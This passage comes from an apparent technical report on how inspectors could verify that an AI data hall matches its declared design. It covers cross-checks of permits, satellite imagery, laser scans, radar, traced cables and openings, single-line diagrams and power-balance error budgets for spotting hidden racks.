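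| 20.8 MW × 1.2 | About 25 MW at the meter | The capacity in the grid connection filing |
| 60 m × 40 m | 2,400 m² | The combined area of all rooms, walls and shafts, and the building permit |

Suppose the grid connection filing gives 30 MW instead of 25. The extra 5 MW would be enough for 32 more racks (2,304 accelerators) and their cooling. The operator may have reserved this capacity for an extension, which should then appear under planned changes. If it does not, the analysts would ask the operator about the extra capacity before the visit.

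Backup equipment makes these comparisons less precise. Data centres often install it so that one unit can fail without stopping the computers. Engineers write N for the equipment the normal load requires, N+1 for one spare unit and 2N for a complete duplicate. If the example hall had 3 MW generators, nine would carry its load, a tenth would be a normal spare, and an eleventh would stand out. But a hall with a 2N supply would have transformers for 50 MW, and inspectors could not tell from the ratings alone whether the second set was a reserve or fed something else. Meter readings can help distinguish the two, once inspectors have confirmed where the meters are.

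Every cable in the topology has two ends, so the number of ports in use should be exactly twice the number of cables. The floor plan, penetration schedule and topology should also agree on routes. If the topology lists a cable between two rooms, the schedule should list an opening in each wall the cable passes through.

A careful operator could produce false drawings that pass all these tests by leaving a hidden room off the floor plan, its breaker off the single-line diagram and its pipes off the cooling diagram, then adjusting the totals to match. The desk check is better at finding honest mistakes and careless lies. To catch a careful lie, the analysts need records that the operator did not write for them.

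### Permits, utility records and satellite images

A building permit usually comes with plans of the structure, a grid connection filing gives the power requested, and a generator permit gives the number or capacity of the machines. Most of these begin as the operator's own statements, so their agreement with the questionnaire is weaker evidence than it looks. They are still useful because the operator often files them years earlier and with a different authority. To make a false declaration match them, the operator would have had to plan the deception before construction or change the public record later.

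Records from other companies are more independent. An electricity utility knows what it has built and what it delivers. Baker and colleagues suggest that public statements and confidential documents from data-centre suppliers could reveal hidden sites. The same documents could also help check a declared site. If the cooling supplier has delivered 12 coolant distribution units and the diagram shows 10, the analysts can ask where the other two are.

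Krawec describes a database that the IAEA built to collect this kind of information. It gathers news, government publications, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry by hand, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. She considers a similar database for AI highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer.

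Operators have less influence over satellite images than over any other outside record. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two very large sites with what companies and public bodies said about them.

One site is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which the developer Khazna announced in October 2024. Khazna said then that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before supports this. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was still not quite complete in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", a possibility noted in the study. An operator can likewise dispute any discrepancy with its declaration if "complete" has no agreed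 definition.

The other site is Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. The images show three substations. The local utility had published capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two of them, and the third is about as large as the 150 MW one, so the analyst estimated another 150 MW. The utility later confirmed that it was building a substation to supply that amount. The analyst needed the utility's figure for the neighbouring substation because the image alone gave only the size of a concrete lot.

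Comparing the number of gas turbines at Colossus with xAI's permits comes closest to the check an inspectorate would want. According to the study, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines by July, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Campaigners had sent an aeroplane to take the spring photographs, although the Federation of American Scientists argues that a satellite could also have found the 35 turbines.

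The method worked because the turbines stood outdoors and there were 20 too many. The study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and the example hall is half the size of the smallest site. Ordinary satellite images cannot show racks, chips or indoor chillers. They may not show whether a substation serves the data centre or a neighbour, and a cable can run underground. Cloud can hide a site for long periods.

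Estimates of power from cooling equipment are also rough, because an analyst can count the fans in an image but cannot see how fast they turn. Epoch AI counted the cooling towers and chillers at Colossus and estimated its power at about 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. The difference between the low and high estimates equals the power of 12 example halls.

Images are more informative during construction. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that pictures of a foundation, taken before the roof goes on, could show how many rows of racks are planned. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, which is sufficient for the main features of a large site according to the study, the example hall would measure 120 by 80 pixels. A basement would be visible as an excavation for only a few weeks, so the inspectorate would need to order images taken in that period. Each recent high-resolution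 image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, much less than an inspection.

Thermal satellite images might help check finished buildings. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can measure heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which would cover the example hall's roof with about 17 by 11 pixels. That may be enough to show a warm corner where the plan has a storeroom, but a hidden rack that shared the main cooling loop might not warm the roof. The study leaves thermal imaging for future research.

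### What operators already report

Data-centre operators in the European Union already submit part of what the questionnaire would cover. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. Each year, their operators report to a European database:

- the total floor area and the floor area of the computer rooms
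- the installed computing power and the amount of backup in the power and cooling systems
- the total energy consumption, which they measure at every supply, including generators
- the energy that the computing equipment uses
- the bandwidth in and out, and the amount of data that crosses it

The Commission and the national government can see the figures for each site, but must keep them confidential. The public sees only national and European totals. Operators must keep a record of their meters and measurement points for at least ten years, and an inspectorate could compare that record with the single-line diagram.

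The rules require no floor plans, power diagrams, lists of openings or cable lists. They identify a data centre's location only by municipality. If the building has another main purpose, such as offices, the reported floor area covers just the computer rooms and the equipment that supports them. This makes sense for energy statistics, but an inspector would want to look for hidden computers in the rest of the building.

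The threshold is also high enough that a separate site with three of the example hall's racks, which hold 216 accelerators and draw 390 kilowatts, would not have to report. At a larger site, the yearly totals are too coarse to reveal one rack. Under the regulation, power usage effectiveness is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy of its computing equipment. It is 1.2 for the example hall, and one undeclared rack, with its cooling, would raise it to about 1.21.

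The new regulation would add public labels that grade energy and water use. The European Parliament and the Council have two months from September to object, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). InfoCom reports that governments would get time to check submissions before the labels appear, and that sites used only for defence and civil protection would be exempt. An agreement on AI could hardly accept that exemption, because it would exclude some of the sites that other States would worry about most.

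The July draft of the regulation moved the measurement of computing energy to the individual rack, as the law firm Linklaters explains in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). Operators who install rack-level meters would have much better data for a desk check. For now, the scheme depends mainly on what operators submit, but the draft requires the Commission to review the scheme by the end of 2028 and to consider partial certification or auditing of the reported figures.

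Commercial certification comes closer to comparing drawings with a building. The Uptime Institute, which rates data centres for reliability, certifies design documents and constructed facilities separately. For a constructed facility, its engineers visit and test whether the power and cooling systems perform as designed. They look for faults that could stop the computers, so they have little reason to search an office wing or trace a spare fibre. But an operator that has been through the process should already have organised power and cooling drawings, so those fields of the questionnaire would take it much less work.

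## Finding undeclared rooms and openings

After the desk review, inspectors have to check whether the building's layout matches its floor plans. A false wall in a plant room, shaft or corridor could hide a few racks, so inspectors would want to measure every room and compare the total with the building's external dimensions. A tape measure would be enough for a single room, but a laser scanner makes it practical to measure a whole data hall.

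### From laser distances to a floor plan

The scanner stands on a tripod and sends out a narrow beam of light, which reflects off the first surface it hits and returns. If the round trip takes time t and light travels at speed c, the surface is at distance d = ct/2. For a wall 10 metres away, the round trip takes 67 billionths of a second. Some scanners instead vary the brightness of a continuous beam and calculate the distance from the delay in the returning pattern.

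As the beam sweeps around the room, the scanner records its horizontal angle θ and its angle above the horizontal φ. Software then converts each distance into a position:

x = d cos φ cos θ, y = d cos φ sin θ, z = d sin φ

Millions of these positions make up a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture in which inspectors can measure the distance between any two points. Bean and colleagues give the range of the IAEA's scanner as about 80 metres, slightly more than the 72-metre diagonal of the example hall.

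Racks and pipes block most of a scanner's view, so inspectors have to scan from many positions. Software joins the scans by shifting and rotating each one until the surfaces it shares with its neighbours line up. Small errors accumulate from room to room. To check for them, inspectors can return to the starting point by a different route and see whether the last scan aligns with the first.

To compare the cloud with a floor plan, the software takes a horizontal slice at about chest height, where the walls appear as lines. It rotates and shifts the slice until the corners match those on the plan. It should not stretch the slice, because stretching could make a room that is a metre too short appear to fit. Survey marks outside the building, visible through open doors, tie the indoor scans to the outdoor ones. Any wall that is still out of place after alignment needs an explanation.

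Jung, Lebrun and colleagues report in *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification* that a scan takes a few minutes and is accurate to a millimetre. Some of them work for the European Commission research centre that developed the system, and they give no test results for the accuracy figure. But inspectors looking for hidden rooms need only centimetre accuracy, so the scanner would still be good enough if its real accuracy were several times worse. If the example hall needed 100 scanning positions at five minutes each, the scanning alone would take a little over eight hours. Inspectors could also use the finished point cloud as the reference model for later visits.

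### The closure test

Every square metre inside the outer face of a building is either room or wall. If inspectors subtract all the rooms and all the walls from the outside footprint, nothing should be left:

unexplained area = outside footprint − rooms and shafts − walls

The table applies this closure test to the example hall, with a hidden space for 14 racks. Racks in a row share their aisles, so the calculation allows 3 square metres for each, or 42 in all. The 14 racks would hold 1,008 accelerators, almost 9 per cent of the declared number. All figures are illustrative.

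| Measurement | Calculation | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Outside footprint | 60 m × 40 m | 2,400 m² |
| Outer walls | 200 m of wall, 30 cm thick | about 60 m² |
| Inner walls | 300 m of wall, 20 cm thick | 60 m² |
| Rooms and shafts that inspectors can enter | Sum of the scanned areas | 2,238 m² |
| Unexplained | 2,400 − 60 − 60 − 2,238 | 42 m² |

A false wall across the end of a room 20 metres wide could hide 42 square metres of floor space if it stood 2.1 metres in front of the real wall. Someone standing in the room might notice nothing wrong.

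The test works only if the measurement errors are much smaller than the hidden space. If inspectors placed every outside wall 1 centimetre too far out, the error around the 200-metre perimeter would be about 2 square metres. Errors in wall thickness matter more. Suppose the drawings show 300 metres of inner wall as 20 centimetres thick, but it is really 10. Inspectors who trusted the drawings would count 30 square metres of floor as wall, which is enough to hide ten racks.

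Inspectors therefore have to measure wall thickness. They can do this with a tape at a doorway, but the wall may be thicker further along. Scans from both sides are better, because the combined point cloud shows the distance between the two faces at every point. With thickness measured to within a centimetre, the inner walls would contribute an error of at most 3 square metres. Adding the perimeter error brings this to 5 square metres, so a gap of 42 square metres would stand out clearly.

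The closure test would not reveal a room for a single rack, which needs about 6 square metres, hardly more than the possible error in the total. Inspectors could still find it by checking the gaps between rooms one at a time, since two metres between the back of one room and the back of the next is suspicious even if the total looks right. The closure test is useful as a first alarm, but a map of the gaps would catch smaller spaces.

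The same subtraction works vertically. The height of the roof above the ground floor should equal the clear height of the room plus any space above the ceiling and the thickness of the roof structure. Neither test would detect a basement, because it lies under the declared footprint and below the floor that inspectors measure from.

### Behind panels and under floors

Bean and colleagues point out that a scanner shows only what an inspector could already see. It records the front of a wall panel, the underside of a false ceiling and the top of a floor tile, but nothing behind them.

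Ground-penetrating radar can detect objects inside or beneath a concrete slab. One antenna sends short radio pulses into the floor, and another receives the echoes from anything with different electrical properties, such as a steel pipe or an air-filled space. Jung and colleagues show radar data from a concrete beam in which the pulses travelled at 12 centimetres per nanosecond. At that speed, an echo that arrives after 5 nanoseconds comes from 30 centimetres down, because the pulse travels down and back.

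The radar's range depends mostly on the material. Jung and colleagues give a range of up to 15 metres in dry sand, rock or concrete, but sometimes less than 1 metre in wet ground or clay. Higher frequencies show finer detail but do not reach as deep. The IAEA used antennas of 250 and 500 megahertz, and the beam data came from a 1.5-gigahertz antenna. In concrete, the wavelength is about 48 centimetres at 250 megahertz and 8 centimetres at 1.5 gigahertz. Radar can usually separate two layers about a quarter of a wavelength apart, which is about 12 centimetres at 250 megahertz and 2 centimetres at 1.5 gigahertz.

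A low-frequency antenna would therefore suit a search for an undeclared basement, and a high-frequency antenna would suit a search for a conduit in the slab. Neither is likely to reveal a single optical fibre. Closely spaced reinforcing bars reflect much of the signal, and a continuous metal deck under the concrete blocks it. Jung and colleagues show an echo from a metal box below a floor, but they do not report how often the radar misses buried objects or raises false alarms. An inspectorate would have to measure both rates on real data-hall floors.

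Infrared cameras can show warm pipes and rooms behind a surface. The IAEA's camera can detect temperature differences of 0.1 degrees Celsius. The near surface of a wall warms by roughly the temperature difference across the wall, multiplied by the share of the total thermal resistance that comes from the thin layer of air on that surface. By this estimate, if a hidden room is 10 degrees warmer than the room next door, a plain plasterboard wall between them would be about 2.5 degrees warmer than its surroundings. With 10 centimetres of mineral wool inside the wall, the difference falls to about 0.4 degrees.

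The camera could detect either difference in a quiet office. In a data hall, hot air from the racks can warm one stretch of wall by several degrees more than the next, so the smaller difference would be easy to miss. The operator could also remove the difference by cooling the hidden room to the temperature of its neighbour. Infrared may be more useful outdoors. Jung and colleagues show an image, taken at the end of a sunny afternoon, in which a building's floor slabs and inner walls are visible through its outer surface because they store heat differently.

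The most reliable method is to open a sample of the hidden spaces and look. *UFC 4-133-01N* (2005), a set of US military building criteria, warns that false ceilings and raised floors provide "a means of concealment". It requires at least one quickly removable panel, 18 inches (46 centimetres) square, for every 400 square feet of false ceiling or floor. At that rate, a raised floor under the whole example hall would have about 65 panels. The document gives the metric equivalent of 400 square feet as 142 square metres, which is almost four times as large and would require only 17 panels. A data-hall agreement could adopt the stricter 400-square-foot figure at little cost, since most raised floors already consist of removable tiles.

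Inspectors should choose the panels on the day of the inspection. For a solid wall, they could ask the operator to drill a small hole and then insert a borescope, a thin camera on a flexible tube. Operators would reasonably object to dust near running machines and to damaged fire seals, so drilling makes sense mainly where a scan, the radar or the infrared camera has already shown something unexplained.

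### Numbering and tracing the openings

A hidden room needs power and cooling, so inspectors can also look for one by following cables and pipes. Each opening in the declared penetration schedule would need its number written on both sides of the wall, and inspectors would mark its position in the point cloud.

Inspectors would then visit each opening on the schedule, and also walk along each wall, floor and ceiling looking for openings that are missing from it. The second check matters more, because an operator who hides a cable is unlikely to list its hole. A scan can help find pipes and cable trays, but the gaps between its points may be wider than the hole for a fibre, so inspectors would also have to look closely at places where a fibre could pass, such as door frames and the edges of trays.

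At each opening, inspectors count what goes in on one side and what comes out on the other. They follow each bundle to the equipment at both ends, or at least to the next numbered opening. The entries below are invented.

| Opening | Declared | Found | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-031 | 12 power cables from the switchgear room to the hall | 12 cables on both faces | Follow them to their breakers and busways |
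| P-047 | 48 fibre cables from the hall to the network entry room | 48 on the hall side, 47 on the other | Find where the missing cable ends, and open the wall if necessary |
| P-052 | Spare conduit, empty and capped | Cap in place, one cable inside | Trace the cable to both ends |
| None | Nothing | Two insulated pipes through the back wall of a storeroom | Follow the pipes and ask to enter the space behind |

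The mismatch at P-047 might be a counting mistake, or the cable might turn off inside the wall, in which case the closure test should show an unusually thick wall there. An operator could defeat the count by splicing two cables inside the wall, so inspectors would also want to trace some cables from end to end, electrically or optically.

A building with fewer openings is easier to check. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) set the rules for the secure rooms where US agencies handle intelligence secrets. Builders must minimize openings through the rooms' outer surfaces. Electricity should enter at a single point, and pipes or cables that serve other areas need special approval to cross the room. Builders may install a conduit for future use if they fill it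 with sound-absorbing material and cap it.

The designers of a new data hall could follow most of these rules, although a hall with duplicate power supplies needs more than one entry point. They would have to change the rule on ducts. In a secure room, a duct opening needs steel bars or a grille, and a port for inspecting them, if it is larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres). That limit makes sense for keeping people out, but a much smaller opening could carry the power, coolant and data for several racks.

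### Visits during construction

Many of these checks are easier before the building is finished, which is why IAEA inspectors visited Rokkasho from the excavation onwards. For a data hall, four visits might be enough: one to the excavation, one before the main floor is poured (while any conduit is still visible on the reinforcing bars), one before the walls are closed and one before the ceilings go up. The IAEA encourages operators to plan for verification before they start to build or modify a plant, and a data hall operator who did the same could schedule these visits without stopping work.

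The US rules for secure rooms include a system for documenting construction. Before anyone awards a building contract, a site security manager writes a construction security plan, and the official who will later accredit the room approves it. The manager inspects the site periodically and reports departures from the plan within three business days. Walls must run from the true floor to the true ceiling so that nobody can climb over them above a false ceiling. A checklist for the finished room records details that will later be hidden, such as how the builders attached steel mesh to the studs.

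Abroad, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center adds surveillance by technicians who know the building trades. At new facilities, they watch uncleared workers install utilities where the lines enter the building and then fill the trenches. An agency that extends a secure room into space it did not previously control has to strip that space as far as possible and rebuild it. A data-hall inspectorate could ask for something similar, at least for the walls and floors next to the racks, when an operator converts an old warehouse that no inspector saw being built.

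*Concept to Clearance* (2026), a set of slides from the Society of American Military Engineers, advises designers to include typical construction details in their documents and to have contractors "build to the drawings" instead of to the regulation. This would suit an inspectorate too, because a wall is easier to compare with a drawing than with a general rule.

These rules protect a trusted occupant against outsiders. In a data hall, the occupant is the operator under inspection, who also hires the builders, so a site security manager employed by the operator would be no safeguard. The inspectorate would need its own people on site, or sealed cameras that the operator could not redirect.

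### The Moscow embassy

The United States learned how much construction access matters when it built a new embassy in Moscow. Former defence secretary James Schlesinger explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Millions Needed to Salvage New U.S. Moscow Embassy* that, under a 1972 agreement, each country's embassy would follow its host's building practices. This let the Soviets cast the building's concrete parts in their own factories.

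The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compares this project with the new Soviet embassy in Washington. In Moscow, no American supervised the factories, and 20 to 30 US Navy construction personnel watched 600 to 800 Soviet labourers, at best one for every 20. In Washington, about 30 Soviet supervisors watched an average of 100 American workers, roughly one for every three. The supervisors accepted only concrete poured on site. According to the building's architect, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1987), they also X-rayed each piece of steel the night before it went up.

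US intelligence agencies believed they could neutralise any listening devices they found. They had signs of extensive bugging by 1982, but Soviet workers stayed on the site until the summer of 1985, and the search began in earnest only after they left. By then, the structure was finished. Inspectors found devices throughout it, and the Senate committee concluded that the building's security would always be in significant doubt. It recommended demolition, although the government had already spent $23 million on the building.

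One reason for the doubt was that the devices were part of the structure. *The Crisis of Security at State*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation critical of the State Department, quotes an assistant secretary admitting that the government had not foreseen this. Unnamed intelligence sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Tiny U.S. Embassy 'Bugs' Called Decoys for Big Ones* claimed that the small microphones were decoys to draw attention away from whole prefabricated sections that could transmit. If so, each microphone found may have made the search look more successful than it was.

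Drawings did not settle the matter either. In an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), a former official recalls that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the new head of the KGB gave the US ambassador what he described as all the plans for bugging the building. The former official did not know whether the plans were complete. The Los Angeles Times' *The Spying Game Returns With an Old-Fashioned Bug* reports that the State Department eventually decided to replace the top two floors with four new secure ones.

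A rack of accelerators is far easier to find than a microphone in a concrete beam, since it takes up floor space and uses over 100 kilowatts. A late inspection of a data hall would therefore not fail as badly as the one in Moscow. An optical fibre cast into a concrete panel is more like the microphone, because it might leave no visible opening except where it emerged behind a cabinet. To guard against such fibres, an inspectorate would need to see the panels before or during casting, or require the operator to pour those walls on site.

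### Modules that arrive closed

The IAEA faces a similar problem with small modular reactors because manufacturers plan to build large parts of them in factories. According to *IAEA Design Information Verification Authorities for Small Modular Reactors*, a 2019 conference paper from two US national laboratories, a factory may assemble a module before inspectors can make their usual checks at the construction site. The IAEA's right of access might not extend to the factory, which may hold no nuclear material and may be in another country.

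Some small modular reactors (SMRs) are designed to leave the factory with the fuel sealed inside. The NPT does not oblige nuclear-weapon States to let the IAEA verify this fuel on their territory. *Safeguards by Design for SMRs* (2024) warns that if such a State exports a sealed reactor, the IAEA could have difficulty verifying the fuel after delivery, particularly if it has not received the design information beforehand. Whitlock's 2024 slides of the same title list seals for factory-sealed cores among the measures that still need development.

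Otto, Donnelly and colleagues are less worried in *Design Information Verification At Small Modular Reactors*. They screened the designs closest to deployment and judged that most potential issues would not significantly weaken verification. Modules that block access to essential equipment were among the main exceptions. They suggest that States and manufacturers commit to helping with design checks when they export reactors. This is an expert assessment of planned reactors, so it may prove too optimistic in practice.

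Data-centre builders also use prefabricated modules, from frames of switchgear and pumps to containers with racks, pipes and cables already in place. These are easier to inspect than a sealed reactor because they contain no nuclear fuel or radiation. An operator can switch one off and unbolt its panels. The main drawbacks are that this interrupts computing and may void a manufacturer's warranty.

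Delivery day is a good time to measure the modules, because all their outside faces are still visible. A false end wall that hid one rack in a 12-metre container would shorten the inside by more than a metre, which a handheld laser meter would show at once. Cables inside the wall panels are harder to find. Inspectors could look for them by visiting the factory or by opening a random sample of modules after delivery. Random selection would prevent the manufacturer from knowing which modules to leave free of hidden cables.

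If k of N modules contain something undeclared and inspectors open n of them, the chance of opening at least one altered module is

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a hall consists of 20 modules, two of which have a hidden cable. By opening five, inspectors would have a 45 per cent chance of picking at least one of the two, and by opening ten, 76 per cent. If only one module is altered, the chance falls to 25 and 50 per cent, so a factory visit may be cheaper than opening enough modules to be confident.

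An agreement would have to give the inspectorate the right to make that visit, including when the factory is in another country. The US secure-room rules already require prefabricated structures to meet the same standards wherever the manufacturer builds them. The rules also warn officials that a manufacturer's claim to have met those standards may not be accurate.

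## Comparing the power diagram with the installed supply

The cables that feed a hidden room usually start at a breaker in the switchgear. Inspectors can look for them by tracing the supply from the street to the racks and comparing each piece of equipment with the operator's single-line diagram. They can then check whether the equipment they traced accounts for the metered power.

### Reading a single-line diagram

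Large sites receive alternating current on three conductors, or phases. All three run through the same equipment, so the diagram shows them as one line. The grid connection is usually at the top and the loads at the bottom. Two overlapping circles or a pair of coils represent a transformer, a small square or cross is a breaker, and a circle with a G is a generator. A thick bar is a busbar, a metal conductor from which several circuits branch.

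The US Department of Energy's handbook *Electrical Diagrams and Schematics* (1993) covers the symbols for open and closed breakers, which inspectors need to tell apart because only a closed breaker carries current. It also covers current transformers, ring-shaped devices that scale a large current down to one that a meter can measure.

The numbers beside the symbols are ratings, in amperes for a breaker and in kilovolt-amperes (kVA) for a transformer. For modern computing equipment, a kVA is almost the same as a kilowatt. The power P on a three-phase circuit is then approximately

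P = √3 × V × I

where V is the voltage between phases and I is the current in each. A 130-kilowatt rack needs about 181 amperes at 415 volts, but only 7 at 11,000 volts. Inspectors therefore have to judge a cable by its voltage as well as its thickness. Fourteen hidden racks and their cooling would need about 115 amperes at 11,000 volts, which one fairly ordinary cable could carry.

A drawing may show only part of a system, according to Electrical Engineering Portal's *Learn To Interpret Single Line Diagram (SLD)*. If a line runs off the edge of one sheet, inspectors should find where it continues on another.

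Most operators will already have a diagram, because utilities and others require one. PPL Electric Utilities' *One-line Display Standards* requires customers to show their transformers, breakers, emergency generators and any ties (switches that join two sections of the supply). An inspectorate could ask the utility for its copy. *Electrical One line Documentation Guidelines* (2025), from the defence company BAE Systems, requires more detail, including the size and number of conductors and every connected load. An older edition of the US military criteria *UFC 3-520-01* tells designers to include metering and to record changes during and after construction.

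Electrical safety is another reason to keep the drawing accurate, since an electrician who trusts a wrong diagram may touch a live conductor. EC&M's *Safety-Related Maintenance* lists sections on single-line diagrams in two US standards, one for workplace safety and one for maintenance. The Kansas Department of Labor lists up-to-date, legible diagrams among the requirements for a maintenance programme. An operator with a hidden circuit would have to endanger its own staff or keep a second, accurate set of drawings. Inspectors should therefore ask to see the copy that electricians use in the switchgear room and compare it with the declared one.

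### From the grid connection to a rack

Many of the conductors are live, so inspectors would need the operator's electricians to open cabinets and operate switches. Inspectors could see some connections only during planned maintenance, when the operator switches a section off. The table lists what they would compare along the route.

| Equipment | On the diagram | What inspectors compare on site |
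|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Incoming lines, voltage and meter | Number and route of the cables at the site boundary, and anything connected before the meter |
| Transformers | Ratings and voltages | Nameplates, and the cables on both sides |
| Main switchgear | Breakers, ratings and ties | Breaker positions, cable sizes and the destination of each circuit |
| Generators | Number, ratings and transfer switches | Nameplates, output cables, fuel pipes and running-hours counters |
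| Battery systems | Ratings, number of units and bypass circuits | Nameplates, output cables and the load on the display |
| Busways | Current ratings and tap-off boxes | The full length of each busway, and every box along it |
| Racks | Circuits and power supplies | Breaker labels, cables and the number of power supplies |

Inspectors have to trace the power supply in both directions. If they start at a declared rack and work back to the grid, they confirm that the rack's supply matches the diagram, but they miss any cable to an undeclared room. To find such a cable, they have to start at the switchgear and follow every outgoing circuit to its end.

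A way is a place for an outgoing circuit in a switchboard. A spare way may be empty or hold a breaker for future equipment. Inspectors would check that a way declared as spare has no cable attached and that any breaker in it is open. A seal on the breaker would show on the next visit whether anyone had closed it.

Ties also need checking, because closing one to a neighbouring building can let power into the hall through an unmetered route. PPL Electric Utilities' standard covers ties on the utility's own network as well as those inside the customer's site.

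A small second supply can be easy to overlook at a large site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an older substation next door to Colossus supplied 8 of the 150 MW that xAI was receiving there in May 2025. That 8 MW would run 51 racks at the example hall's 156 kW per rack, including cooling and losses.

The running time of generators matters as well as their number. Backup generators normally run only for short tests and during grid failures. If the grid has been reliable but a backup generator's counter shows thousands of hours, the generator has probably been supplying power every day.

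### Why spare capacity is ordinary

If the trace shows that the installed equipment could supply twice the declared load, this is only weak evidence of cheating, because an honest hall with a 2N supply would look the same. In a 2N hall, each rack has two supplies that normally carry half the load each, and either can carry all of it if the other fails. In the example hall, such a reserve could run another 160 racks.

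Manufacturers recommend this kind of reserve. NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications*, a guide for an older generation of servers, requires separate feeds to the power strips in a rack, and backup from batteries and generators. It advises a design with no single point of failure. NVIDIA repeats the general recommendation for its GB200 systems, which need 1.2 MW for each standard group of racks.

Vertiv's *High Density Reference Design for AI* (2024) is a published plan for six such groups. It has 48 computing racks at 130 kilowatts and 48 support racks at 14 kilowatts, for a total computing load of 6.9 MW. Four power systems share each part of the load so that any three can carry it, an arrangement called "4 to make 3". In principle, this requires only a third more capacity than the load. But the plan lists eight uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), the units that contain or control the batteries,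 at 1,700 kVA each. Their total of 13,600 kVA is nearly twice the computing load.

The racks also have spare capacity. Each computing rack has eight 33-kilowatt power supplies, 264 kilowatts in all, for a load of 130 kilowatts. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, for newer hardware, lists four 110-kilowatt power supplies and gives a figure of "up to 240 kW". Vertiv's *High Density Reference Design for AI* (2025) has less reserve in its UPS units, with 4,000 kVA for a computing load of 2,512 kilowatts.

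Vertiv's 2024 plan also shows that honest documents can contain discrepancies. Its summary lists 1,200 kVA UPS units, four for every two groups, which would make 12 units instead of eight. The summary and the component list also differ on the UPS units for the cooling system. An inspectorate that treated every such mismatch as a violation would accuse many honest operators. The plan also includes 12 racks that have no computing load and hold only cables, and inspectors would want to open them.

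Reserve capacity may not stay idle, either. *Flex* proposes data centres with no reserved power. They would use the backup capacity to run more servers, relying on the duplication that some workloads already have in software. Microsoft reports that it has reduced reserved power to zero in its most modern data centres, which made hundreds of megawatts available to customers. An operator could add undeclared racks in the same way without installing another transformer. To find them, inspectors need to know how much power the hall uses.

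### The power balance

Electricity that enters the hall and does not go to a declared rack must go to cooling, become heat in the electrical equipment, or supply something undeclared:

unexplained power = metered input − metered racks − cooling and electrical losses

The result will never be exactly zero because every measurement has an error. The table shows an error budget for the example hall. Its percentages are assumptions, though 0.5 per cent matches a common accuracy class for large customers' electricity meters.

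| Quantity | Power | Assumed error | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered input | 25 MW | 0.5% | 125 kW |
| Metered racks | 20.8 MW | 1%, shared by all meters | 208 kW |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 4.16 MW | 10% | 416 kW |
| Combined | | | about 480 kW |

If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(125² + 208² + 416²) ≈ 480 kW

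The rack meters need more care because their errors may not be independent. If each of the 160 meters had its own random error of 1.3 kilowatts, the total error would be only about 16 kilowatts. But meters from one manufacturer may all read 1 per cent high or low, and the errors would then add up to 208 kilowatts. It is safer to assume the larger error.

Inspectors might treat the combined error as one standard deviation and set the alarm at twice that value, 0.96 MW, or about six hidden racks with their cooling. If errors are normally distributed, about one correctly declared hall in 44 would still set off the alarm. Inspectors would miss a hidden load of 0.96 MW half the time, and would catch 95 per cent of cases only if the hidden load were about 1.76 MW, or 11 racks.

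The 14 hidden racks in the example would draw about 2.2 MW, including cooling. That is four and a half times the combined error, so they would go undetected in fewer than one case in 100. Five hidden racks would probably go undetected, though. Their 360 accelerators could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, on the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for the MIRI draft.

The hall's efficiency affects the threshold more than the generation of its chips does. The example hall has a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.52 across 644 responses, though recent buildings routinely achieve 1.3 or better. With the same racks and percentage errors, the alarm would start at about 1.3 MW (about 8 racks) for a PUE of 1.3, and at 2.2 MW (about 11 racks) for a PUE of 1.52.

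Rack power has risen quickly. Lenovo Press gives 135 kilowatts for a GB300 rack, with peaks up to 155, while Vertiv's 2025 plan allows 142. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. If every rack in the example hall drew 227 kilowatts, the errors would grow in proportion, so the threshold would still be about six racks. But if someone hid the newer racks in a hall full of older ones, four would be enough to trigger the alarm.

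### Better meters and smaller balances

Cooling and electrical losses contribute most of the error because the first calculation only estimates them. Suppose cooling accounts for 3 MW of the 4.16 MW, and inspectors meter it separately with an error of 1 per cent, or 30 kilowatts. The remaining 1.16 MW of losses, still uncertain by 10 per cent, has an error of 116 kilowatts. The combined error falls to about 270 kilowatts, and the alarm starts at 0.54 MW.

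This lowers the threshold to four racks. The threshold would be slightly lower if hidden racks did not share the main cooling system. Because they do, the cooling meter already counts the power used to cool them, and each hidden rack adds only about 137 kilowatts of unexplained power instead of 156. If inspectors also halved the rack meters' shared error by checking them against an accurate reference meter, the threshold would fall to about three racks.

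A balance for the whole hall would still miss a single rack, because the 0.5 per cent error in the input meter alone is 125 kilowatts, almost as much as one rack draws. Inspectors could instead calculate a balance for each row. If a row has ten racks and draws 1.3 megawatts, the same percentage errors are 6.5 kilowatts for the meters on its busways and 13 kilowatts for its racks. The alarm threshold would be about 29 kilowatts, so an extra rack on those busways would be obvious.

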